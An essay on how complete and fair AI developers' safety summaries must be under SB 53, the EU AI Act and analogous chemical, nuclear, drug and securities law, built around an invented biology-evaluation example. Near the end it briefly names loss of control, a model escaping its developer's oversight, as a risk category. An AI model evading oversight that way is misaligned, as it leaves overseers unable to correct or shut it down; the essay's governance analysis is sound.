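An official who cannot check a summary has to hope that it is complete. No summary contains everything, so whether it is complete depends on what the reader needs it for. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from a network of government AI institutes, similarly advises testers to keep a prompt fixed when comparing how models respond to it, but to adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do. A table of scores from identical prompts might give a customer all the information needed to choose a product, but give an official who is worried about weapons very little.

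Regulators and researchers have defined completeness in at least three ways: enough detail for the reader to judge the study independently, everything material to the decision, or every item on a fixed list. To compare them, suppose the developer in the biology example publishes this paragraph in its system card:

> We tested the model on 150 biology tasks written by specialists. The released version solved nine. Based on this result and advice from outside experts, we conclude that the model does not meaningfully help people without scientific training make biological weapons.

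The company sincerely believes its conclusion, and the rest is true. Its files also show that:

- The model solved 60 of the tasks when it had web search and had not yet been through safety training.
- Another AI model graded the answers, and nobody compared its marks with a biologist's.
- The company had started a different biology test and abandoned it after 20 tasks, 12 of which the model solved. Staff suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data.
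- One of the company's own biologists disagreed with the conclusion.

### Enough detail to judge the study

Under Article 3(28) of REACH, the European chemicals law, a robust study summary must describe a study's objectives, methods, results and conclusions in enough detail for a reader to assess the study independently, with little need to consult the full report. *Article 3 Definitions* (2016) defines the full report as either the complete published paper or the test laboratory's complete account of the study. A plain "study summary" covers the same four subjects but needs only enough detail for the reader to judge whether the study is relevant.

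The biology paragraph is not a robust summary, because an official can't tell from it what the tasks involved, how many attempts the model had, what counted as solving a task, whether the model could search the web or who graded the answers. The testing organisation SecureBio has a policy of disclosing some of this. In its public reports, it lists the model configurations it had access to for each evaluation and states where it thinks that access was insufficient.

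The REACH definition covers how fully a company must describe a study, but not which studies it must describe. A developer that treated each of the four configurations as a separate study could write an excellent robust summary of only the lowest-scoring one. The abandoned test may have no full report to summarize. REACH addresses this with a list of required studies, but the AI laws mostly have no such list.

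### Everything material to the decision

*Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires anything a plant operator or licence applicant tells the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to the records that operators have to keep.

Operators must also notify the NRC within two working days when they identify information with significant implications for public health and safety. Failing to do so is a breach only if they recognized that the information was significant. An operator that never analyses a worrying measurement therefore does not have to report it under this part of the rule.

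Nine years before the NRC adopted the rule, a court considered whether an omission could count as a false statement. The Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) wanted to build four reactors at North Anna, Virginia, and had not told the regulator about a geological fault at the site. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975), an NRC licensing board found that the company had made 12 material false statements between 1968 and 1973. It imposed $60,000 in fines, part of the most severe penalties in its history. The NRC's commissioners later upheld seven of the false statement findings and set the penalty at $32,500. VEPCO challenged the ruling in court, while a local environmental group complained that the penalty was too mild.

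In *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the Fourth Circuit upheld the NRC's order and its reading of the law, under which a "material false statement" could include silence on "issues of major importance to licensing decisions". Information was material if a reasonable member of the regulator's staff should consider it in doing their job.

The court also agreed that a company could be liable without knowing that its statement was false. Both sides accepted that VEPCO had believed what it said, and nobody claimed that it had meant to deceive the NRC. The court cited this lack of intent when it rejected the complaint that the penalty was too small.

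The fault turned out not to matter for the plant's safety. In a separate case, described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *North Anna Envtl. Coalition v. NRC* (1976), another federal court upheld a finding that the fault was inactive and required no design changes. A fact can therefore be material even if the regulator would have approved the plant anyway. The NRC's staff needed to know about the fault to establish that it was harmless.

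By this standard, the biology developer should have reported the 60 solved tasks, the abandoned test and probably its biologist's disagreement. The suspected leak may fully explain the 12 successes, but a reasonable official would want to check, and the company's sincere belief that the test was worthless would not excuse leaving it out. Sincerity can matter when judging the company's conclusion, however. The Fourth Circuit accepted that a consultant's opinion was not a false statement, because the consultant sincerely held it and had based it on investigations that were neither inadequate nor negligent.

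A materiality standard covers facts that nobody thought to list on a form. Its weakness is that the developer is the first to judge what is material, and the word "relevant" in the EU Code has the same problem.

### A fixed list of items

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Reed and colleagues used this checklist to grade the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but does not fully cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps human volunteers.

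| Category | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 items) | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it would help; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how the developer made and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, its instructions and whether anyone checked its marks |
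| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them; the prompts, tools and other methods |
| Performance (3) | Representative scores, such as the average and maximum; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none |
| Points of comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and what time and resources they had. If not: the reason, and some other way to interpret the score |
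| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what evidence would have changed it; how the model might soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable doubts or disagreements |

Usually no more than 23 of the items apply to a single test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for an AI grader. Each item has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a full standard, worth one. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it meets the full standard for every applicable item. STREAM therefore has much the same aim as the REACH definition, but specifies what the reader needs.

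The list's designers replaced vague questions about how a test was developed with specific ones, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key, to discourage superficial compliance. All the information must also appear in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that readers would have to look up in somebody else's paper. Applying the list still takes some judgment. Reed and colleagues disagreed about a few items and settled them by majority vote.

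The biology paragraph would earn full marks for the number of tasks, and perhaps partial credit for the score. But a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a very poor test, because STREAM assesses only the reporting. It applies to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer loses no marks for leaving a test out unless that test was an important part of the evidence for its conclusion.

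### Where the definitions disagree

| Missing from the paragraph | Enough to judge the study (REACH) | Material (nuclear law) | On the list (STREAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of 60 tasks | Required, if the four configurations count as one study | Required | Required |
| A sample task | Probably required | Probably not required | Required |
| The unchecked AI grader | Required | Required if its errors could matter to the decision | Required |
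| The abandoned test | Not required | Required | Required only if it was important to the conclusion |
| The biologist's disagreement | Not required | Probably required | Required if notable |
| How long staff had to consider the results | Not required | Rarely required | Required |

The most serious disagreement is over the abandoned test, because that test is the strongest sign of danger after the score of 60. Only the materiality standard clearly requires the company to report it. That standard is also the hardest for an official to apply, since the official can't tell from the summary that the test took place, whereas a missing answer on a fixed list is easy to see.

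A regulator could require both a fixed list of contents and a signed statement that the developer has left out nothing material, including results from unfinished tests.

### The European Model Report

The EU's Model Report combines all three definitions. The Code of Practice lists required contents, makes relevance the criterion for including results, and requires descriptions of methods and some sample outputs to help officials form their own view. The Code clearly covers the 60 solved tasks, but 20 tasks from an abandoned test may not count as relevant evaluation results.

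Under the opening principles of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the detail in a report should be proportionate to the risk, which might excuse leaving out a broken test. But signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its objective of assessing and reducing large-scale risks. Leaving out a test in which the model solved 12 of 20 tasks would be hard to reconcile with that objective.

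Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, works out what another part of the report must contain. Chan wrote the brief for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It concerns the specification of how the model should behave. The Code does not state how detailed this must be, so Chan reasons from its likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit the risks. On this reading, a complete specification includes:

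- every intended behaviour that could significantly affect those risks
- enough detail about each principle to show how it affects them
- how the model should handle significant conflicts between its principles and instructions
- the system prompts for all of the developer's own products that use the model

The word "significant" keeps the task manageable. OpenAI's specification has more than 30 principles, and even 30 principles form 435 pairs that might conflict. (Chan's figure of more than 800 seems to count each pair twice.) The AI Office needs to know what happens when honesty conflicts with withholding dangerous information, but it does not need to know about most of the other pairs.

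Chan also suggests how officials could spot omissions. A developer that tests its model for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic. One that advertises a model's ability to work alone presumably has intentions about how independently it should act. If the specification doesn't cover such a subject, Chan recommends that the AI Office point to this evidence and ask whether the developer left the subject out deliberately. Officials can also compare the system prompts in the report with those that outsiders have extracted from the products.

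These criteria are one researcher's interpretation and don't bind the AI Office, but the method also works for test results. If a company advertises its model as a research assistant that searches the scientific literature, a summary that gives only a biology score measured without web search has an obvious gap. An abandoned test is harder to detect this way, because the company's advertisements and plans may contain no sign of it.

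### What SB 53 means by "summary"

California's SB 53 does not define "summary", but its wording implies a small minimum. The law requires summaries of the risk assessments and, separately, of their results, so a company that wrote only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable would arguably not meet that minimum. The biology paragraph probably would, because it includes a result.

A developer could argue that the law requires no more than this. REACH shows that lawmakers can require a robust summary and define it, but California's legislature did neither. A court would have to stretch the ordinary word "summary" to make it include STREAM's 28 items.

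The ordinary meaning of "summary" does set some limit, however. Someone who describes only the defence's evidence has not summarized a trial, and a company that reports the nine solved tasks from a biology assessment but leaves out the 60 has not summarized the results. This is a reasonably strong argument for including the worst important result, but a much weaker one for including sample questions or the grader's instructions, which a fair summary could omit.

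The confidential summaries about internal use have a different purpose, so they need different contents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, and that rules designed for released models may miss the resulting risks. A score for the released version with its safeguards on might not reflect the risks of the version used internally. Officials would need to know which version the staff use and what tools and permissions it has.

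The timing of summaries also matters, because a period of internal use could begin and end between two of California's quarterly summaries. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

### Hard cases

Testers often have good reasons to abandon a test, such as a software bug or leaked answers. NAAIMES recommends that testers who refine a test in stages document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A summary doesn't need the full log, but it could include a line on each abandoned test saying what it measured, why testers stopped it and its results so far. In the invented case, an official who read "12 of 20 solved; stopped because answers may have leaked" could ask the company to repeat the test with new questions.

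Developers often test a model before they finish training it. Earlier versions are often less capable, so their scores may understate the risk. Under STREAM, the developer should state whether the tested version is the one it released and, if not, estimate how their abilities differ. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a version without safeguards won't always score highest. OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, which is another reason to report scores both with and without safeguards.

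A null result, in which a test finds no sign of danger, is informative only if the test could have detected danger if it existed. A summary reporting that a model never succeeded at a task is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a model with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of failing all ten (0.74 to the tenth power). About 300 straight failures would be needed to bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent.

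The meaning of a score also depends on how difficult the test is. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that a model has those skills, so the model would need further testing. Developers should explain such interpretations in the summary, and preferably decide on them before running the test.

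Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer withhold them if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. A dangerous sample question can still be useful after redaction. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that hides the pathogen and the genetic changes but shows what kind of protocol the model had to write, how many steps were redacted and roughly how long they were.

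Redactions can also hide whether the developer removed anything unfavourable. The note that SB 53 requires with each redaction may not reveal this, because "Biological test details, removed for public safety" could refer to the name of a virus or to the score of 60. In a better note, the developer would state whether the missing passage contains a result worse than those still visible, and an independent reader could confirm it. If publishing that might attract people looking for a dangerous model, the developer could send the note only to the regulator.

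### The problem of length

Long lists produce long documents, and a short-staffed regulator may never reach an important result on page 90. People can also start to treat completing a checklist as the goal. Marks (2026), a compliance consultant, warns that completing a process is not the same as understanding an evaluation. Marks welcomes a draft framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) partly because it contains no standard list of tests that every AI system must pass.

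That is a good reason not to treat a full set of answers as proof of safety, which McCaslin and colleagues also warn against. Lists will also need revising, because consistent practices for AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

Length is a less serious problem than it seems. STREAM comes with a three-page template, and its designers found that many items need only a few sentences. Up to 23 items can apply to a test, but the five on interpretation can be answered once for all the tests. If the other 18 needed 30 words each per test, they would fill about 11 pages (5,400 words) in a report on ten tests. Officials would find details such as the model version and the number of attempts in the same place in every report, and the developer could put its conclusions and least favourable results on the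 first page.

Making a text more complete sometimes adds very little length. Chan's example is a rule against helping to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which leaves it unclear whether the model may provide general facts about them. Adding the four words "even general factual information" would settle the question. The biology developer could have fixed the worst omission in its paragraph by adding one sentence: "With web search and before safety training, the model solved 60."

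## When a true statement counts as misleading

Suppose the biology developer adds everything its paragraph left out, so that the new system card covers all four configurations, the unchecked AI grader, the abandoned test and the biologist's disagreement. The developer writes in bold on the first page that the model "showed limited ability in biology, solving nine of 150 tasks". The score of 60 is on page 88, in a table row labelled "other configurations". An official with an hour to read the card would probably come away with the same impression as before, although the summary is now complete.

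Fairness is a separate standard from completeness. It concerns the impression the whole document gives, which depends on emphasis, order and wording as well as content. "The model failed most of the tasks" and "The model solved 60 tasks written by specialists" both describe a score of 60 out of 150. Simula's reviewers made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Rules that require balance

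The FDA regulates emphasis in prescription drug advertising. Under its rule, 21 CFR 202.1, a company that promotes a drug's benefits must balance them with information about side effects and who should not take the drug. The FDA may treat an advertisement as misleading if the risks are less prominent or harder to read than the benefits, taking into account headlines, layout, contrast and white space. A company can't correct a misleading claim by putting a brief true statement in a separate part of the advertisement.

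Under the rule, an advertisement may also be misleading if it relies on a study too poorly designed to support the conclusion, gives an average without the range of results around it, or cites statistical significance to support a claim that has no demonstrated medical importance.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to make their communications with clients "fair, clear and not misleading". A firm that tells ordinary retail customers about a possible benefit must also indicate the risks fairly and prominently, and must not obscure important warnings. The average member of the intended audience should be likely to understand the information. By that standard, a page that is fair to a specialist at the AI Office could be unfair to an emergency-management official in California.

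Neither rule applies to AI safety summaries, but a regulator could easily adapt them. The biology developer would then have to put both scores on the first page, in the same type and the same units. But balance doesn't require equal space. A developer with 40 sound tests that found nothing and one doubtful alarm would mislead officials by giving the alarm half the page.

### Which omitted facts are material

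American courts have developed the law of half-truths mostly in securities cases, where investors claim that a company misled them. These rules bind an AI developer only where securities law applies, for instance when it sells shares or makes public statements that affect people who trade them. Securities law would rarely cover a confidential summary for a state agency. In cases outside securities law, a court may use these decisions as a guide but doesn't have to follow them.

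The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34 per cent of TSC and wanted to acquire all its assets. The two companies sent shareholders a document recommending the deal. It cited an investment bank's favourable opinion, which mentioned the "substantial premium" that TSC's shareholders would receive over current market prices.

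Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy National's shares later at a fixed price. Using the warrants' market price of $5.25, a shareholder would have calculated a premium of 22 per cent on TSC's common stock. But the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50, and the document didn't mention this. At that value, the premium was 2 per cent.

The companies replied, reasonably, that TSC's share price had risen since they set the terms, perhaps because investors had heard about the deal. At the earlier share prices, the premium was 14 per cent even with the lower value for the warrants. A lower court had ruled against the companies without a trial, but the Supreme Court reversed because reasonable people could disagree about whether the omission was material.

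Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have thought it important when voting. Disclosing it need not have changed the vote, but it must have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder "might" consider important, because frightened managers would bury shareholders in trivial information.

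The equivalent reader of a safety summary is an official deciding whether to inquire further. That official would want to know about the score of 60, but not about a spelling mistake in one of the tasks.

Safety tests often concern disasters that may never happen, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) shows how courts deal with uncertain events. Basic publicly denied merger talks that were under way. According to NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, investors who sold their shares before the merger announcement said the denials had kept the price down. The Court held that the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and its magnitude.

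This makes small probabilities matter much more in AI safety than in most business decisions. Suppose a test result raises the estimated chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to one, so an official would want to know about the result even though the disaster remains very unlikely. A developer could object that every odd transcript becomes material if the imagined disaster is large enough. That would recreate the flood of trivia the Court wanted to avoid, so the evidence still has to shift the probability by a meaningful amount.

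### Opinions and the work behind them

A developer's conclusion that its model "does not meaningfully help" amateurs make weapons is an opinion. The leading case on misleading opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. When it sold shares, it said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks.

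The Court held that an opinion is a false statement of fact if the speaker doesn't believe it or if it contains a false fact, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. The biology developer wrote that its conclusion rested partly on advice from outside experts. If no outside expert had given advice, that part of the sentence would be false even if the company sincerely believed its conclusion.

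An opinion can also mislead by implying that the speaker did work they didn't do. The Court's example is a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer. An investor would expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry first. The investor would also be misled if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite, because investors expect an opinion to fit the information the company has.

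The company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its statement. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer doubted it, the company could leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer proved right. By the same reasoning, the biology developer might be able to leave out its biologist's disagreement if several better-qualified colleagues had agreed with the conclusion. It would have a much weaker case for leaving it out if the dissenter was its only specialist in viruses.

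Whether a true statement is misleading also depends on its context. Readers expect more care in a formal filing than in casual conversation, and more investigation behind a specific claim than a vague one. They also consider warnings elsewhere in the document. The Court said that companies can avoid liability by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Omnicare should have disclosed one lawyer's warning that a contract carried a "heightened risk".

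Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the outcome but not with this part of the reasoning. He thought that someone who relies on an expert also trusts the expert to decide how much investigation is enough, so an expert who sincerely considers the investigation adequate might be incompetent but has not misled anyone. AI developers could make the same argument about elicitation, since specialists disagree about how much effort a test needs. Seven justices rejected Scalia's approach, partly because companies know things about their business that investors can't find out.

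Lower courts have given companies some leeway. In the Second Circuit's *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig.* (2016), investors complained that a drug company had been too optimistic about getting its drug Lemtrada approved. The court noted that the FDA had publicly said it preferred double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. It held that these sophisticated investors would not have been misled, and that companies need not disclose every piece of information they have.

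*Omnicare* applied Section 11 of the Securities Act, under which the company selling the shares can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Applying the *Omnicare* standard to fraud claims, which require proof of intent or recklessness, is more contentious, and Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* questions whether it belongs there.

### Half-truths and silence

The Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains almost 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit of 0.5 per cent for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41 per cent.

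Investors argued that Macquarie had committed fraud by breaking Item 303, a disclosure rule that requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their business. The Court unanimously disagreed. The fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids leaving out facts needed to make "statements made" not misleading, so a court must identify a statement before it can decide whether an omission made that statement misleading.

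A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning, according to the passage quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*.

The investors argued that readers know companies must report important trends, so they take silence to mean that there are none. This resembles the inference behind unravelling in economics, and it may be a sensible way to read a filing. The U.S. Supreme Court still refused to treat such silence as a misleading statement, because doing so would turn a rule against fraud into a general duty to disclose.

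Macquarie's silence could still break other rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce Item 303 itself, and Section 11 expressly covers omitting facts that a registration document must contain. Without a duty to disclose, however, silence is usually safe. *Basic* had already treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence, which led an SEC lawyer quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988) to complain that companies would always be safe giving that answer.

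### What SB 53 prohibits

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The penalty provision mentions only large developers, so the act provides no penalty for a smaller one that violates the first prohibition.

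The California Legislature did not limit this section of the law to filings such as the summaries, so it also applies to blog posts, interviews and answers to officials. The subject matter it covers is limited, however. A misleading claim about how a model handles conversations about self-harm would usually fall outside it, because the harm would not reach the law's threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model.

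The act does not define "materially" or "misleading", or state whose impression counts. A court could borrow the test from *TSC* and ask whether the missing fact would matter to a reasonable reader, but it would have to choose the reader. That could be an ordinary Californian, a customer or a safety researcher for a transparency report, though for a confidential summary it would more naturally be the official who receives it. Developers would benefit if the court chose a specialist, who would already know the weaknesses of AI tests, as Sanofi benefited from having sophisticated investors.

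The state has a good argument for a broad reading, because the legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings call for "timely and accurate information". The developer's best reply is that a court shouldn't penalize a developer for breaking a standard nobody defined, especially when the act encourages best practice in disclosure but doesn't require it.

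#### The good-faith exception

The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption does not cover a sincere statement based on an obviously inadequate test, because relying on such a test is unreasonable. It also does not cover a statement that the developer knew was deceptive, even if a careful company could have made it.

SB 53 is therefore more lenient than Section 11 of the Securities Act but stricter than the fraud rule, since carelessness may be enough to violate it. The word "reasonable" also makes Scalia's approach difficult to apply here, because a developer's own belief that its test was adequate isn't enough. But there is no agreed minimum standard for elicitation, so expert witnesses would probably disagree about what a reasonable developer would have done.

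It is also unclear whether a developer must prove its good faith or the Attorney General must disprove it. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied the general rule that a party claiming an exemption from a statute must show that it qualifies. If that rule applies to SB 53, a developer would have to produce evidence of its good faith, probably including the test records. If the Attorney General has the burden instead, a developer with sparse records is in a stronger position.

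One commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* guessed that the exception would be hard to overcome in court. Another worried that the prohibition would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk. A third replied that companies must publish their frameworks and assessments anyway. That is a good answer for the required summaries, but a developer can still decline to discuss risk in an interview.

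#### Pure omissions under SB 53

The prohibition covers "statements" and has no separate clause on omissions. It almost certainly covers half-truths, since a half-truth is a misleading statement, but probably not pure omissions. The state could argue that a transparency report is one long statement and that leaving out a whole subject makes it misleading, but investors made a similar argument in *Macquarie* and lost.

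The state has a stronger case under a different provision, which a large developer violates if it fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". The transparency report must summarize the results of the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, so a report that omits an assessment altogether is arguably not compliant. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so it wouldn't excuse this failure. If the omission was accidental, that would affect only the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

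### Europe and California's older law

The EU's AI Act permits fines for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A court applying the American fraud rule would need to find a statement that an omission made misleading, but the AI Office doesn't, because the Act also covers "incomplete" information.

It is less clear whether the phrase covers a Model Report, which a developer files without a formal request. The phrase appears in the same clause of Article 101 as the duty to answer requests, so a developer could argue that it concerns only those answers. The AI Office could reply that nothing in the phrase itself limits it to them.

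California's unfair competition law, which predates SB 53, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a case about Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, the California Supreme Court confirmed that the law covers true statements likely to deceive the public. A system card that reassures customers could fall under the same rule, although a developer would probably argue that the card is a scientific report, not advertising. A pure omission generally counts as misleading only if the company had a duty to disclose the fact.

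SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact. A breach of SB 53 might also be an "unlawful" practice under the older law, so smaller developers that aren't subject to SB 53's penalty could still be liable under that law. A developer could argue that because only the Attorney General may sue for SB 53's penalty, nobody else should be able to enforce the act indirectly.

US federal law imposes no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model, according to a September 2026 explainer by the broadcaster CNA. But the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misrepresented its models' safety, including by concealing known weaknesses.

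| Rule | Does it cover half-truths? | Does it cover pure omissions? | Does good faith excuse the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, Section 11 | Yes | Yes, if the document had to contain the fact | No |
| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes | No | Yes, unless it was reckless |
| SB 53, misleading statements | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| SB 53, required documents | Only if the document is not compliant | Yes, if the document had to contain the item | No exception in the act |
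| EU AI Act, answers to requests | Yes | Yes, within the scope of the request | Not if it was negligent |
| California unfair competition law | Yes | Only with a duty to disclose | Generally not |

### Four statements put to the test

In each of these invented cases, a large developer publishes a true statement, or none, in its transparency report under SB 53.

#### "No significant uplift was found"

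Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from other sources. Suppose the testers asked the model each question once, without tools, and didn't try to get around its refusals.

The developer would say that it reported what it found and did not claim the model was harmless. Officials who read safety reports should know that a test can miss things.

The state would reply, following *Omnicare*, that the sentence implies a serious search. The state would probably win if the testers knew that stronger methods existed and that a similar model had done much better with them, because the developer would have left out the fact that a reader most needs. If the testers honestly considered their effort normal for the industry, the outcome would depend on what "reasonable" means in a field without a settled standard.

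"Significant" can also mislead. Suppose that four of 20 volunteers complete a task without the model and eight of 20 complete it with the model. The success rate has doubled, but under the usual statistical tests the difference could easily be due to chance, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant uplift". A scientist may take this to mean that the study was too small to tell, while an official may take it to mean that the model hardly helped. The developer can avoid this confusion by reporting how many volunteers succeeded in each group.

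#### "External experts tested the model"

The experts had two days. One person working 16 hours and spending five minutes on each transcript could read about 190 of the 6,000 transcripts from the biology test, which would leave no time to run new tests.

The developer's best argument is that a short test can be a good one. Two days may be plenty of time to check a single safeguard, and the sentence contains no claim about how long the experts spent. If brief access is common in the industry, an informed reader would not assume that the experts had months.

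Whether the sentence is misleading depends largely on how the developer uses it. It hardly matters that the experts had only two days if the sentence appears in a list of people the company thanks. But if the developer cites the experts as a reason for releasing the model, a reasonable official would want to know how little time they had, and there is a strong case that the statement is misleading.

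The state may not need to prove that anyone was misled. SB 53 requires a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and saying only that they were involved does not describe the extent. The developer could answer that naming the experts and their task is enough, since the act does not expressly require it to state how many days they were involved.

#### "Below our threshold"

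The model solved 60 tasks. The developer's threshold used to be 50, but it raised the figure to 75 shortly before release.

The developer may have had a good reason to change the threshold. It might have discovered that untrained people with a search engine could solve 55 of the tasks, so a score of 50 showed very little. If it published and explained the new threshold, that information was part of the "total mix", and readers could compare the two figures.

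That argument may fail because of the timing. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. During that period, a reader who looked up the published framework could find a threshold of 50 and wrongly conclude that the model had scored below it. The statement would then be misleading about both the risk and the company's use of its framework. Emails showing that managers raised the threshold because the model had failed would also make it very hard to show good faith.

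The case is harder when a developer disclosed the change to its threshold on time but in a separate document. Under the securities cases, other available information can make a statement less misleading. The FDA's advertising rule is stricter about corrections that appear elsewhere. SB 53 does not settle which approach applies. The developer could remove the doubt by writing "below our threshold, which we raised from 50 to 75 in June".

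#### Silence on a whole category of risk

The report covers biological weapons and hacking but does not mention the risk that the model could escape its developer's control.

If a developer's report doesn't address a risk at all, this is a pure omission, and the ban on misleading statements probably doesn't apply. The developer could also argue that SB 53 requires it to summarize the assessments it carried out, and that it carried out none on that risk.

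That defence depends on the developer's framework. If the framework promised an assessment and the developer skipped it, the developer broke its own framework, which is a separate violation. If the developer did the assessment but left it out of the report, the report is probably not compliant. The hardest case is a framework that never covered loss of control. The act requires a framework to describe how the developer identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it defines that risk to include a model evading control. The state could call the framework inadequate, but the developer would answer that the act only requires it to describe its approach, however limited.

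A single general sentence could make an omission misleading. If the developer writes "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk and found the risk acceptable", it has made a claim about the whole category, which by law includes loss of control. If it doesn't mention loss of control, that claim is a half-truth. A developer that writes only "We assessed the model for biological and hacking risks" has described its work accurately, and an official can see what to ask about next.

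## How omissions are found

Readers can spot some omissions in a summary safety report by comparing documents that the developer has published. To find others, officials need a second set of filings, a register of tests, the underlying record or help from someone inside the company.

### Comparing a developer's own documents

Because SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, anyone can compare the framework with a new model's system card and look for promises the company hasn't kept. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this in September 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

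The accusation is based on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. As Forlini reads the document, OpenAI committed to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September had no tiers and no sections matching the four categories.

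OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had rated these models under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three versions of the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

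This answer is fair for hacking and weapons. The top hacking tier in the new framework describes much the same ability as the "Critical" level in the old one, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra as Critical can work out the tier. The accusation is also weak on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI defined no tiers for it and said in the framework that its approach there was still exploratory.

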